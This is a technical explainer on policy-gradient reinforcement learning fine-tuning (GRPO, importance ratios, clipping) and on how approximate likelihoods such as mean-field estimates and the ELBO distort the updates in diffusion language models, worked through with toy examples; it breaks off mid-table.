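# How approximate likelihoods in reinforcement learning fine-tuning distort what gets reinforced

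## Why the update needs the probability of an output

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning trains a language model further after it has learned to imitate text. The model generates outputs for a set of prompts, a reward function scores each output, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward function may be a program that compares a final answer with a known solution, or a second model that predicts human judgements of quality. Developers use this training to improve mathematical reasoning and programming, and to bring a model's answers closer to what people prefer.

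Besides the reward, the standard methods need the probability that the model gives to each output, and especially how that probability changes with the model's parameters. Software can calculate this for most language models, which write from left to right. For diffusion language models, which fill in a text in no fixed order, the calculation usually takes too much computation, so developers use a substitute they can compute, called a surrogate likelihood.

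### From expected reward to a gradient

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an output, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model produces $y$ when given $x$. Training tries to maximise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

The reward of a given text does not depend on $\theta$. Only the probabilities do, so the gradient is $\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. That sum runs over every possible text and nobody can enumerate it. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns it into an average over texts that the model itself generates:

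$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The policy gradient method samples outputs from the model, scores them, multiplies each score by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and averages the results. ("Policy" is the field's word for a model regarded as a rule for choosing actions.) The gradient of the log-probability is $\nabla\pi$ divided by $\pi$, where $\pi$ is the output's probability, and dividing by $\pi$ corrects for likely outputs being sampled more often.

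Raw rewards make this estimate noisy, so implementations subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a proof that this does not change the estimate's expected value. If $b$ does not depend on the output, the expected value of $b\,\nabla\log\pi$ is $b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$. The reward minus the baseline is the output's advantage, $A$.

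### One update on four answers

Suppose a model answers the same question four times and a checker returns the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.5, which serves as the baseline, and the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. With $g_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of answer $i$, the parameters move in the direction

$$\tfrac14\big(\tfrac12 g_1+\tfrac12 g_2-\tfrac12 g_3-\tfrac12 g_4\big)=\tfrac18\,(g_1+g_2-g_3-g_4).$$

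The simplest model to try this on can give only these four answers. It has a separate adjustable score for each, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the probabilities start at 0.40, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20. The update raises the scores of the two correct answers and lowers those of the two wrong ones by the same amount. If that amount is 0.2, the new probabilities are about 0.48, 0.12, 0.24 and 0.16. Each correct answer is now roughly a fifth more probable, and each wrong answer roughly a fifth less.

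The group mean includes the output's own reward, so the baseline does depend on the output. Liu and colleagues note that the resulting estimate is proportional to one that compares each output with the mean of the others, so this dependence only changes the estimate by a constant factor. In the example, the mean reward of the other three answers is one third, and the first answer's reward is two thirds higher. Three quarters of that difference is the 0.5 above.

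### GRPO, the importance ratio and clipping

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, builds on exactly this comparison within a group. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), learns its baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops that network and, for a group of $G$ outputs to one prompt, sets

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

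The saving sacrifices little performance in principle. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that with enough data GRPO performs as well as an idealised algorithm with access to the model's true expected reward. Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable. In the four-answer group it only turns advantages of ±0.5 into ±1, but in a group of 64 with a single correct answer, it raises that answer's advantage from 0.98 to nearly 8. Liu and colleagues object that this gives very easy and very hard questions extra influence, and they remove the division. Much of the work on diffusion models also removes it, using the reward minus the group mean.

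Generating text is expensive, so training software often takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the model is no longer the one that wrote the outputs. The importance ratio corrects for the difference:

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the batch. Over a long text this number is unstable. If each of 500 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) becomes 1 per cent more probable, the ratio for the whole text is about 145. PPO and GRPO therefore compute a ratio for each token separately, which Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, describe as an approximation to the full ratio.

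Clipping then limits how far a single batch can pull the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the product $\rho A$ with

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" moves $\rho$ to the nearer limit if it lies outside the range, and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. When the advantage is positive, the gradient vanishes once the ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$. When the advantage is negative, it vanishes once the ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$. A ratio that has moved the wrong way keeps its gradient, so the software can still repair an output that has a positive advantage but has lost probability. In the toy model, one step brought the ratios to about 1.2 and 0.8. A second step of the same size would carry all four answers past the limits, and further steps on that batch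 would have no effect.

On seven simulated robot-control tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 without it, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, but it doesn't bound the ratio itself, so gradients from other outputs can still carry it past the limit. How much clipping matters depends on how often the software reuses a batch. *DeepSeekMath* took one step per batch, which keeps every ratio at 1, while Ou and colleagues used eight updates per batch to train diffusion models.

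The last ingredient is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. GRPO subtracts $\beta$ times an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For each token the estimate is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1.$$

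*DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.04. The penalty makes most sense when the reward comes from a learned model, which is reliable only for text similar to what it was trained on. Liu and colleagues omit the penalty because their reward is a rule that checks the final answer. When developers keep it, the update also needs probabilities to compute the penalty.

### The effective weight

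All these devices act on the same thing, the number that multiplies the gradient of a log-probability. *DeepSeekMath* calls it the gradient coefficient. The term here is effective weight: the multiplier that remains after advantage, ratio, clipping and normalisation have done their work. For token $k$ of output $i$ in GRPO, leaving the KL penalty aside, it is

$$w_{i,k}=\frac{c_{i,k}\,\rho_{i,k}\,A_i}{G\,|y_i|},$$

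where $|y_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens and $c_{i,k}$ is 0 if clipping has removed the token and 1 otherwise. (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, writes the coefficient in the same way for a variant without the length.) While all ratios equal 1, every token of an output has the same weight, and one can speak of the weight of the output as a whole. The KL penalty adds $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$ to the numerator. A token that has become twice as probable as it was under the reference model thus receives a push of −0.02 at *DeepSeekMath*'s setting, against advantages of ±1 in the four-answer group.

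Even when every probability is exact, the effective weight can differ from the weight the reward alone would give. If the two wrong answers in the example are 100 and 400 tokens long, they have the same reward and advantage, but dividing by length gives the longer one a quarter of the shorter one's weight. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours long wrong answers and explains part of the growth in answer length that others had taken as a sign of emerging reasoning skill. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the two divisions, its incorrect answers became substantially shorter.

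### Where an exact log-probability comes from

An autoregressive model, one that writes each token after reading all the earlier ones, has only one route to a given sequence of tokens. The probability of the sequence is a product of conditional probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y^k\mid x,\,y^{<k}).$$

Once the text exists, a single pass through the network gives every term in the sum, because the network can process all positions in parallel while predicting each token only from those before it. The sum is exact for the software that computes it, but the software that generated the text may have used slightly different probabilities.

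A masked diffusion language model instead starts from a row of mask symbols. At each step, the network outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position, given the prompt and the tokens already in place. The software uses a decoding rule to choose which positions to fill, draws tokens for them, and repeats the process until no masks remain. One step can fill several positions, which makes generation fast. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models of this type have grown from 8 billion to 100 billion parameters but still trail the best autoregressive models in quality.

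The price is that many routes lead to the same text. Take a two-token output, "good morning", and suppose the network gives these probabilities:

- "good" with both positions masked: 0.5
- "morning" once "good" is in place: 0.8
- "morning" with both positions masked: 0.2
- "good" once "morning" is in place: 0.5

Filling from left to right produces the text with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Filling from right to left gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The two products would agree in a perfectly trained network, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. If the decoder picks the order at random, the probability of "good morning" is the average, 0.25. Two orders are easy to average, but ten tokens have 3.6 million orders and twenty have more than $10^{18}$. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUEL* that steps which fill several positions at once add still more. Each order also needs its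 own series of passes through the network, because the partial texts used as input differ from one order to another.

The example also shows that the probability of a text depends on both the diffusion network and its decoding procedure. "Good morning" has probability 0.25 if the decoder fills the positions in random order, 0.40 if it fills them left to right, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 if it fills both at once. The distribution that the network and procedure together produce is called the sampling distribution.

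Most large diffusion models fill positions by a fixed rule, such as most confident predictions first, rather than at random. Turok and colleagues prove that such a rule leaves only one possible order for any given text, so replaying the generation step by step recovers the exact log-probability. The usual term in this literature, "intractable", is therefore too strong for these decoders. The obstacle in training is the amount of computation, because the replay needs one network pass for each filling step and training has to compute a gradient through every step. Ou and colleagues put the typical number of steps between 50 and 1,000.

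### The evidence lower bound and the gap

The commonest substitute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. For a masked diffusion model, in the form that Ou and colleagues use, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{U}[0,1]}\ \mathbb{E}_{y_t}\Big[\frac1t\sum_{i:\,y_t^i=\text{mask}}\log p_\theta(y^i\mid y_t,x)\Big]\ \le\ \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The software estimates it by drawing a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1, masking each token of the finished output with probability $t$ to obtain $y_t$, and adding up the log-probabilities the network gives the hidden tokens. It multiplies this sum by $1/t$, which *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains as compensation for the share of tokens hidden. A few random maskings give a usable but noisy estimate. The same quantity is the original network's training objective, so the code for it already exists.

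*TUBE* (Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues, 2026) writes the true log-probability as the logarithm of the text's average probability over filling orders, and the ELBO as the average of the logarithms. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the ELBO can never exceed the true log-probability (Jensen's inequality). For "good morning", the true value under random order is $\log 0.25\approx-1.39$, and the ELBO is $\tfrac12(\log 0.40+\log 0.10)=\log 0.20\approx-1.61$. The gap is the true log-probability minus the ELBO, here 0.22. It is zero when all orders give the text the same probability, and it widens as those probabilities differ more.

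The ELBO is guaranteed to be a lower bound only when positions are filled in random order. Under a decoder that fills both positions at once, "good morning" has probability 0.10, which is below the supposed lower bound of 0.20. Turok and colleagues point out more generally that the ELBO bounds the likelihood of a sampler that hardly anyone uses. From here on, "the gap" means the ELBO's shortfall under random order, and any further difference the decoder introduces is a separate error.

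Ou and colleagues describe the ELBO as empirically tight, whereas Tang and colleagues consider the gap between it and the true value large enough to damage training. The size of this gap can't be determined from the ELBO alone. A measurement by Turok and colleagues on LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, suggests that both descriptions are partly right. On Wikipedia text, the model's perplexity (the inverse of the average probability per token) was 15.29 by the ELBO and 14.50 by exact replay under a confidence-based decoder. That difference combines the gap with the effect of the decoder. It is only about 5 per cent per token, but over a 200-token answer it would compound to a factor of about 40,000 in probability.

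### Rewarded and reinforced

From here on, an update reinforces an output if it raises the output's probability under the sampling distribution, so that the model is more likely to produce it with the same decoding procedure. An update can also reinforce a kind of output, such as solutions that include an arithmetic check. The probability of a kind is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs of that kind, and one can estimate it from how often they appear in fresh samples.

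*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a GRPO advantage measures only how an output compares with others for the same prompt. By design, then, a high reward does not guarantee that an output is reinforced. If all four answers in a group are correct, each advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing beyond the KL penalty. If an output has a reward of 0.6 in a group that averages 0.7, the update pushes its probability down.

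A less obvious separation arises because outputs share parameters. In the toy model every answer had its own score, but in a real network a step that changes one answer changes the others too. For a small step of size $\eta$,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\approx\eta\sum_j w_j\,\langle g_i,g_j\rangle,$$

where $w_j$ is the effective weight of output $j$ and $\langle g_i,g_j\rangle$ measures how far the gradients of two outputs point the same way. Suppose the third answer, a wrong one, repeats the reasoning of the first and slips only in the last line. Let the first answer's gradient have an overlap of 1 with itself, 0.1 with the second answer's, 0.9 with the third's and 0.4 with the fourth's. The sum is then $\tfrac18(1+0.1-0.9-0.4)$, which is negative. The first answer was correct, had a positive weight, and became less probable.

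Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, observed this in autoregressive models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They generated eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the question if some were right and some wrong. They then made a single GRPO update from the original parameters and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers. On some questions it hardly rose, and on others it fell. When they set the negative advantages to zero, the gains became much larger, several-fold on many questions, which identifies the penalties on wrong answers as the main cause. The wrong answers to the worst-affected questions tended to be nearly correct, or correct but in the wrong format. A later analysis of models that use search tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse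 in Agent Search* (2025), likewise derives a stronger effect when wrong answers resemble right ones, and also when the model initially gave the wrong answers a low probability.

The measurement covers one question and one step at a time, so it does not measure how often the losses persist through a full training run, in which updates from other questions may offset them. Training without the penalties also lowered average benchmark performance by 1.3 per cent, so they were not a mistake overall. But these were autoregressive models whose log-probabilities the software could compute exactly, so the mismatch between reward and reinforcement arose without any surrogate in the update.

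## The main approximations and what each leaves out

The approximate likelihoods used for diffusion models differ mainly in how much of the text the network is given when it scores a token. This ranges from only the prompt to the exact partial text that was in place when the decoder filled that position. Using more context usually requires more network passes.

### The mean-field estimate

Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, describe what they believe is the first use of policy gradients on masked diffusion language models. They hide the entire answer and add up the log-probabilities that the network gives to its tokens:

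$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y^k\mid x',\ \text{answer fully masked}).$$

Here $x'$ is the prompt with some of its tokens hidden at random. A single pass through the model gives every term. LLaDA's developers estimated log-probabilities from 128 random maskings of each text, but Zhao and colleagues rejected this because the gradient would have to run through hundreds of passes. Zhao and colleagues instead hid different prompt tokens at each gradient step, which gave a slightly different estimate for the same answer, and found that this let them take more steps per batch while keeping training stable.

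The method works to a degree. With 256-token answers, it raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy from 76.7 to 79.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 19.5 to 31.3 per cent on Countdown, where the model must combine three given numbers to reach a target.

The sum omits the influence of the answer's tokens on one another. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this objection, and *DACA-GRPO* (2026) adds that prediction without context is harder, which systematically biases the estimate. The omission doesn't affect the first token a decoder places, because no other answer tokens are in place yet. In an example from *DiFFPO* (2025), the true and mean-field probabilities of the opening word "Lily" are both 0.430.

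### Two words that have to agree

Suppose a model writes three-word sentences that start with "The". It chooses "cat" or "cats" with equal probability, then adds a verb that agrees with the noun four times out of five. When both words are hidden, the model gives each form of the verb probability 0.5, because the two nouns are equally likely.

| Sentence | True probability | Mean-field estimate |
|---|---|---|
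| The cat sleeps | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| The cats sleep | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| The cat sleep | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The cats sleeps | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The estimate is the same for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The effect on the update is worse. Let the reward be 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 otherwise, so that the mean is 0.8 and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. The word "cat" occurs in grammatical sentences with frequency 0.40 and in ungrammatical ones with frequency 0.10. The average push on it is

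$$0.40\times0.2-0.10\times0.8=0.$$

The sum is also zero for "cats", "sleep" and "sleeps", so the mean-field update does nothing on average. The exact gradient would raise the probability of "sleeps" once "cat" is in place, but that probability does not appear in the mean-field sum. The cancellation is exact only because the example is symmetric. If the model wrote "cat" more often than "cats", the update would favour "sleeps" even when the noun is "cats".

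Judging from its formula, mean-field training should do badly on outputs whose parts have to fit together in one of several possible ways, such as an equation that must produce a target value or a program that must use the variable names it has defined. It should do better when one word or phrase earns the reward by itself, such as a tag that the answer format requires.

Benchmark results from Ou and colleagues only partly fit this. On Countdown, which usually allows several correct equations, d1's method averaged 33.9 per cent on LLaDA and 30.8 on Dream-7B, another open diffusion model. Their own method, which scores tokens in context, reached 81.0 and 66.8. On GSM8K the two methods were within four points of each other. The Sudoku results are harder to explain, because d1's method raised LLaDA only from 15.7 to 22.2 per cent but raised Dream from 8.5 to 61.7. One possible reason is that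 a Sudoku normally has a single solution, so the clues determine every cell. A network that could work out the cells from the clues alone would lose little by ignoring the other cells of its answer.

### Each token's share of the ELBO

The ELBO restores some of the missing context, since it scores hidden tokens while other parts of the answer remain visible. It is a sum over tokens, and the part that belongs to token $k$ is

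$$\mathcal{L}^k_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t}\Big[\frac1t\,\mathbf{1}[y_t^k=\text{mask}]\,\log p_\theta(y^k\mid y_t,x)\Big].$$

GRPO needs a ratio for every token, so UniGRPO, the method introduced in *MMaDA* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), uses this share in place of an autoregressive model's conditional log-probability. It keeps the prompt intact, hides a random fraction of the answer and scores only the hidden tokens. The fraction changes from one gradient step to the next, so the network scores the same answer at different stages, from nearly blank to nearly complete.

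A random mask leaves some tokens unscored. *DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces coupled-GRPO, which draws masks in complementary pairs. One mask hides exactly the tokens that the other leaves visible, so each pair scores every token once. Gong and colleagues prove that this pairing reduces the variance of the estimate. Training on 21,000 examples improved their 7-billion-parameter model's score on EvalPlus, a programming benchmark, by 4.4 per cent.

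The trouble is that a token's share is not the probability of anything. In the "good morning" example, the network gave "morning" a probability of 0.8 after "good" and 0.2 with both positions masked. The share of "morning" averages the two logarithms:

$$\tfrac12(\log0.8+\log0.2)=\log0.4.$$

Suppose a model gives a word probability 0.8 when it fills in the text in one order and 0.2 when it uses another. The word's share of the likelihood bound is the average of the two log-probabilities, which is $\log 0.4$, although neither order gives the word probability 0.4. If "evening" is the only alternative, its probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so its share is also $\log 0.4$, and the two "probabilities" add up to 0.8 instead of 1. Only the sum of the shares over all tokens is meaningful, as a lower bound on the log-probability of the whole text. Ou and colleagues conclude that using a ratio of individual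 tokens' shares in GRPO introduces an inconsistency of unknown size.

UniGRPO departs further from the ELBO because it drops the factor $1/t$. For a two-token answer, the ELBO gives equal weight to the prediction with both tokens hidden and the prediction with one hidden. Without the factor, the prediction with both hidden counts twice as much as the other, which moves the surrogate partway back towards the mean-field estimate.

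With either choice, the software also has to exponentiate the difference between two estimates to get each ratio. *wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) plots token ratios on GSM8K after one update. The ELBO ratios were widely scattered, and the ratios from d1's estimate were often far from them. *wd1* therefore drops the ratio and multiplies each answer's estimated log-probability by a weight computed from that answer's advantage.

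### The ELBO of the whole text

ESPO, the method of Ou and colleagues, treats the whole answer as one action and uses one ratio for it. This keeps the bound intact but brings back the instability of whole-text ratios. They found this version unusable and divided by the number of tokens, $L$:

$$\rho=\exp\Big(\frac{\mathcal{L}_\theta(y\mid x)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}{L}\Big).$$

If each of 500 tokens becomes 1 per cent more probable, the ratio is now 1.01 instead of 145. But this ratio no longer corrects exactly for the difference between the current model and the one that wrote the text. It measures the average change per token, so clipping limits only that average. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a 500-token answer could become more than $10^{39}$ times as probable before clipping removed its gradient. Dividing by the length $L$ also puts a factor of $1/L$ in front of the gradient, so a long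 wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one, as in GRPO.

ESPO needs few passes because it estimates the ELBO from two random maskings. It uses the same masks for both models so that part of the noise cancels, and it also uses Coupled-GRPO's complementary pairs. Generation takes up much of the computation, so training time grows more slowly than the number of masking samples. With 256 generation steps and eight updates per batch, going from one sample to four increased the time for 100 training steps from 5.61 to 9.06 hours.

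Ou and colleagues tested the choice of surrogate separately from the choice of ratio by training on Sudoku with all four combinations of surrogate (mean-field or ELBO) and ratio (one per token or one for the whole answer). Both mean-field runs failed to learn effectively. The ELBO run with token ratios looked promising at first, then became unstable and collapsed. The ELBO run with a single ratio learned quickly, stayed stable and reached the highest reward.

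Both mean-field runs failed, which suggests that the problem there was the lack of context rather than how the software formed the ratio. The token-level run collapsed, which supports the objection to splitting the bound. But that result comes from one puzzle task, and Coupled-GRPO's gains show that token-level training doesn't collapse everywhere. The mean-field result shouldn't be read as universal either, because Dream made progress on Sudoku with d1's method.

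Even the full ELBO leaves out the gap between itself and the true log-probability, and this gap can turn its gradient away from the true gradient. It also ignores how the decoder generates text. Random masking is equally likely to hide tokens anywhere in an answer, whereas a real decoder tends to reach some partial texts often and others never. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) objects that both the mean-field estimate and the ELBO score tokens in contexts unlike those in which the model generated them.

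### Bounds taken block by block

Many diffusion models write in blocks. They finish one stretch of text before starting the next and choose the filling order freely only within a block. A surrogate can use this structure. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, did so while training models of 16 and 100 billion parameters, a much larger scale than the 7 and 8 billion of the experiments above. Their log-ratio is

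$$\log\rho\approx\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big[\log p_\theta(y^b\mid z_n,x)-\log p_{\text{old}}(y^b\mid z_n,x)\big],$$

where $y^b$ is block $b$ of the answer, $n$ runs over a few masking levels and $w_n$ is the weight of each level. The input $z_n$ contains a partly masked copy of the answer together with a complete copy. A restriction on the network's attention lets each block draw only on text that would already have existed when the model wrote it. One pass per masking level therefore scores all the blocks at once.

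This removes part of the mismatch in context, because when the network scores the fifth block, the first four are complete and the sixth is absent, as they were during generation. The order inside each block is still uncertain, and there the surrogate is still a bound under random masking. LLaDA2.1's decoder can also overwrite tokens it has already placed, so it can reach the same text in more ways. Bie and colleagues state that their likelihood estimation supports this editing, but the formula has no separate term for it.

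Their results show that training with such a surrogate is feasible at 100 billion parameters, but they are weaker evidence of the surrogate's accuracy. In its slower, higher-quality mode, the large model averaged 73.54 across the benchmarks, against 72.43 for its predecessor, but this version also introduced editing, which may account for some of the gain.

### The likelihood of the recorded path

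The remaining option is to record how the decoder produced the text and score that history. A path $z$ is the sequence of partial texts $z^0,z^1,\dots,z^T$, from all masks to the finished answer, and its probability is a product over steps:

$$\pi_\theta(z\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(z^t\mid z^{t-1},x).$$

The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end in it, as *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) points out, so the probability of a single path is still only part of it. In the "good morning" example with random order, the left-to-right path has probability 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 and the other path has probability 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so the text has probability 0.25.

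Policy gradients turn out not to need the sum. The reward depends only on the final text, so averaging the reward over texts is the same as averaging it over paths:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(x,y)=\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid x)R(x,z^T).$$

The same identity as before then gives $\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_z[R(x,z^T)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)]$. The software drew the path from the sampler it used and can compute the probability of each step, so the estimate is unbiased for that sampler, with no gap and no assumption about random order.

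Scoring the path takes one network pass per step, as exact replay does. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by calculating the gradient only at the steps where the network's predictions are most uncertain. StepMerge, an earlier method, groups neighbouring steps and scores their tokens as if the decoder had placed them all at once. Both shortcuts give up the exactness that made scoring the path attractive.

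Most path methods leave out the probability of choosing which positions to fill. At each step, the decoder chooses both the positions and the tokens to put there, and the probability of the step is the product of the two probabilities. Decoders usually choose the most confident positions deterministically, and this choice changes discontinuously, so it has no ordinary gradient. Kunde and colleagues treat the positions as fixed and argue that this loses little, because raising a token's probability also raises the network's confidence at that position, which makes the decoder more likely to choose that position again.

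Raajesh, Shah and colleagues disagree in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026). They construct a small problem in which changing the order in which the model fills positions improves the expected reward, but the token-only gradient in that direction is exactly zero. They therefore draw the positions at random, favouring those where the model is more confident, so that the choice of position has a probability and contributes a term to the gradient. Adding this term to StepMerge raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 points on four mathematics and programming benchmarks, each tested at three answer lengths.

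Training used grouped steps, so the gradient was not exact, but the runs differed only in the position term. With the extra passes, the method completed 290 training steps per hour, compared with 360 for a strong method based on likelihood bounds, but it matched that method's final GSM8K accuracy after about 15 hours instead of 18.

### Averaging over filling orders

The choice of path adds noise to the estimate, even when the estimate is unbiased. When a decoder picks the order at random and "good morning" is rewarded, it will have used the left-to-right path in 80 per cent of cases (0.20 out of 0.25). The update then raises the probability of "good" with both positions masked and of "morning" once "good" is filled in. In the other 20 per cent, the update raises the probability of "morning" with both positions masked and of "good" once "morning" is filled in. The reward is the same in both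 cases, so the updates differ only because the decoder happened to pick a different order.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FEROM*, propose to average it out. The gradient of the text's true log-probability is the average of the path gradients, weighted by how probable each order is given the finished text:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\mid y,x}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y,\sigma\mid x)\big],$$

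where $\sigma$ is the order. For "good morning", every update would then combine both paths with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Write $g_{\text{path}}$ for the reward times the gradient of one path's log-probability, and $g_{\text{text}}$ for the averaged version. For a given prompt, the law of total covariance gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(g_{\text{path}})=\operatorname{Cov}(g_{\text{text}})+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(g_{\text{path}}\mid y)\big].$$

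Averaging leaves the expected gradient unchanged and, because the last term can't be negative, never increases the gradient's variance in any direction. It doesn't reduce the variance if each text can arise in only one order, as under the fixed rules that Turok and colleagues analysed. LLaDA's usual decoder can produce the same text in more than one order when it samples with some randomness. It draws a candidate token for every open position and keeps the one with the highest confidence, so the draws at other positions affect which position it fills first.

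The number of orders in the exact average grows extremely fast with text length, so FEROM approximates the average with a fixed number of network passes. FEROM follows the most probable partial texts, scores several tokens in each pass, and branches where another order has appreciable probability. With 256-token answers, the trained model scored 43.9 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 40.0 for the next best method tested. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, it scored 44.0, compared with 50.6 for the best competitor.

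FEROM also leaves out the gradient of the position choice, because training collapsed early when Su and colleagues added it to updates along the recorded path, while the token-only run did not. This appears to contradict the gains that Raajesh and colleagues report, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Su and colleagues deliberately used only two prompts per update to make the gradient noisy, and Raajesh and colleagues clipped the token and position ratios separately. An unbiased gradient requires the position term, but with small batches the term's noise may do more harm than the bias it removes.

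Su and colleagues tested offline how well several surrogates match a nearly correct gradient. They used partly finished programs with 16 positions left to fill, few enough to compute that gradient by averaging over all remaining orders. In the comparison of token gradients, random masking within a block, the idea behind the ELBO, matched less well at every budget than paths drawn from the model's own decoding rule. Left-to-right order did better than random masking but generally worse than those paths. A single path drawn from the decoding rule captured much of the gradient, probably because one order was far more likely than the rest. Branching helped mainly at larger budgets.

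## How the gap diverts an update

When training raises the ELBO of a rewarded answer, part of the rise may come from a narrower gap instead of a higher probability. The ELBO is the true log-probability minus the gap. With $D_\theta$ for the gap, its gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta D_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The update multiplies this gradient by the answer's advantage. Only the first term on the right reinforces the answer. The second term changes how closely the surrogate matches the true probability. The software cannot separate the two terms because it computes only their difference.

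The surrogate can rise while the true probability falls. In the earlier example, "good morning" had probability 0.40 from left to right and 0.10 from right to left, so its true probability under random order was 0.25, and its surrogate was 0.20. If an update moved the left-to-right and right-to-left probabilities to 0.22 each, the true probability would fall to 0.22 and the surrogate would rise to 0.22. The true importance ratio would be 0.88, but the software would compute 1.10.

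The gap's effect on the update depends on how it changes with the parameters. A gap that stays the same does no harm, because its gradient is zero and it cancels when the software divides the new surrogate by the old one.

### Two filling orders

With two equally likely orders, the true probability of "good morning" is the average of the two values, $(0.40+0.10)/2=0.25$, and the surrogate is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.40\times0.10}=0.20$. Suppose another greeting, "hello there", has probability 0.20 in either order, so its true probability and its surrogate are both 0.20. The two greetings then have the same surrogate, although the model writes "good morning" 25% more often.

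For values $p_1$ and $p_2$, the gap is

$$D=\log\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}-\tfrac12\log(p_1p_2),$$

which depends only on their ratio. At a ratio of 4 it is 0.22. At a ratio of 100 it is 1.62, so the true probability is five times the surrogate, and the gap grows without limit as one value approaches zero. The ELBO is furthest too low for texts that the model writes easily in one order and hardly ever in the other.

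The gradients differ too. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of $\log p_1$ and $\log p_2$. For "good morning",

$$\nabla\log\pi=0.8\,g_1+0.2\,g_2,\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}=0.5\,g_1+0.5\,g_2,\qquad \nabla D=0.3\,g_1-0.3\,g_2.$$

The true gradient has the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 derived earlier, whereas the ELBO weights both orders equally.

To see where the push lands, give each of the network's four predictions its own adjustable score, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability. The gradients with respect to these scores are:

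| Prediction | Probability | True gradient | ELBO gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good", both positions masked | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| "morning", once "good" is in place | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
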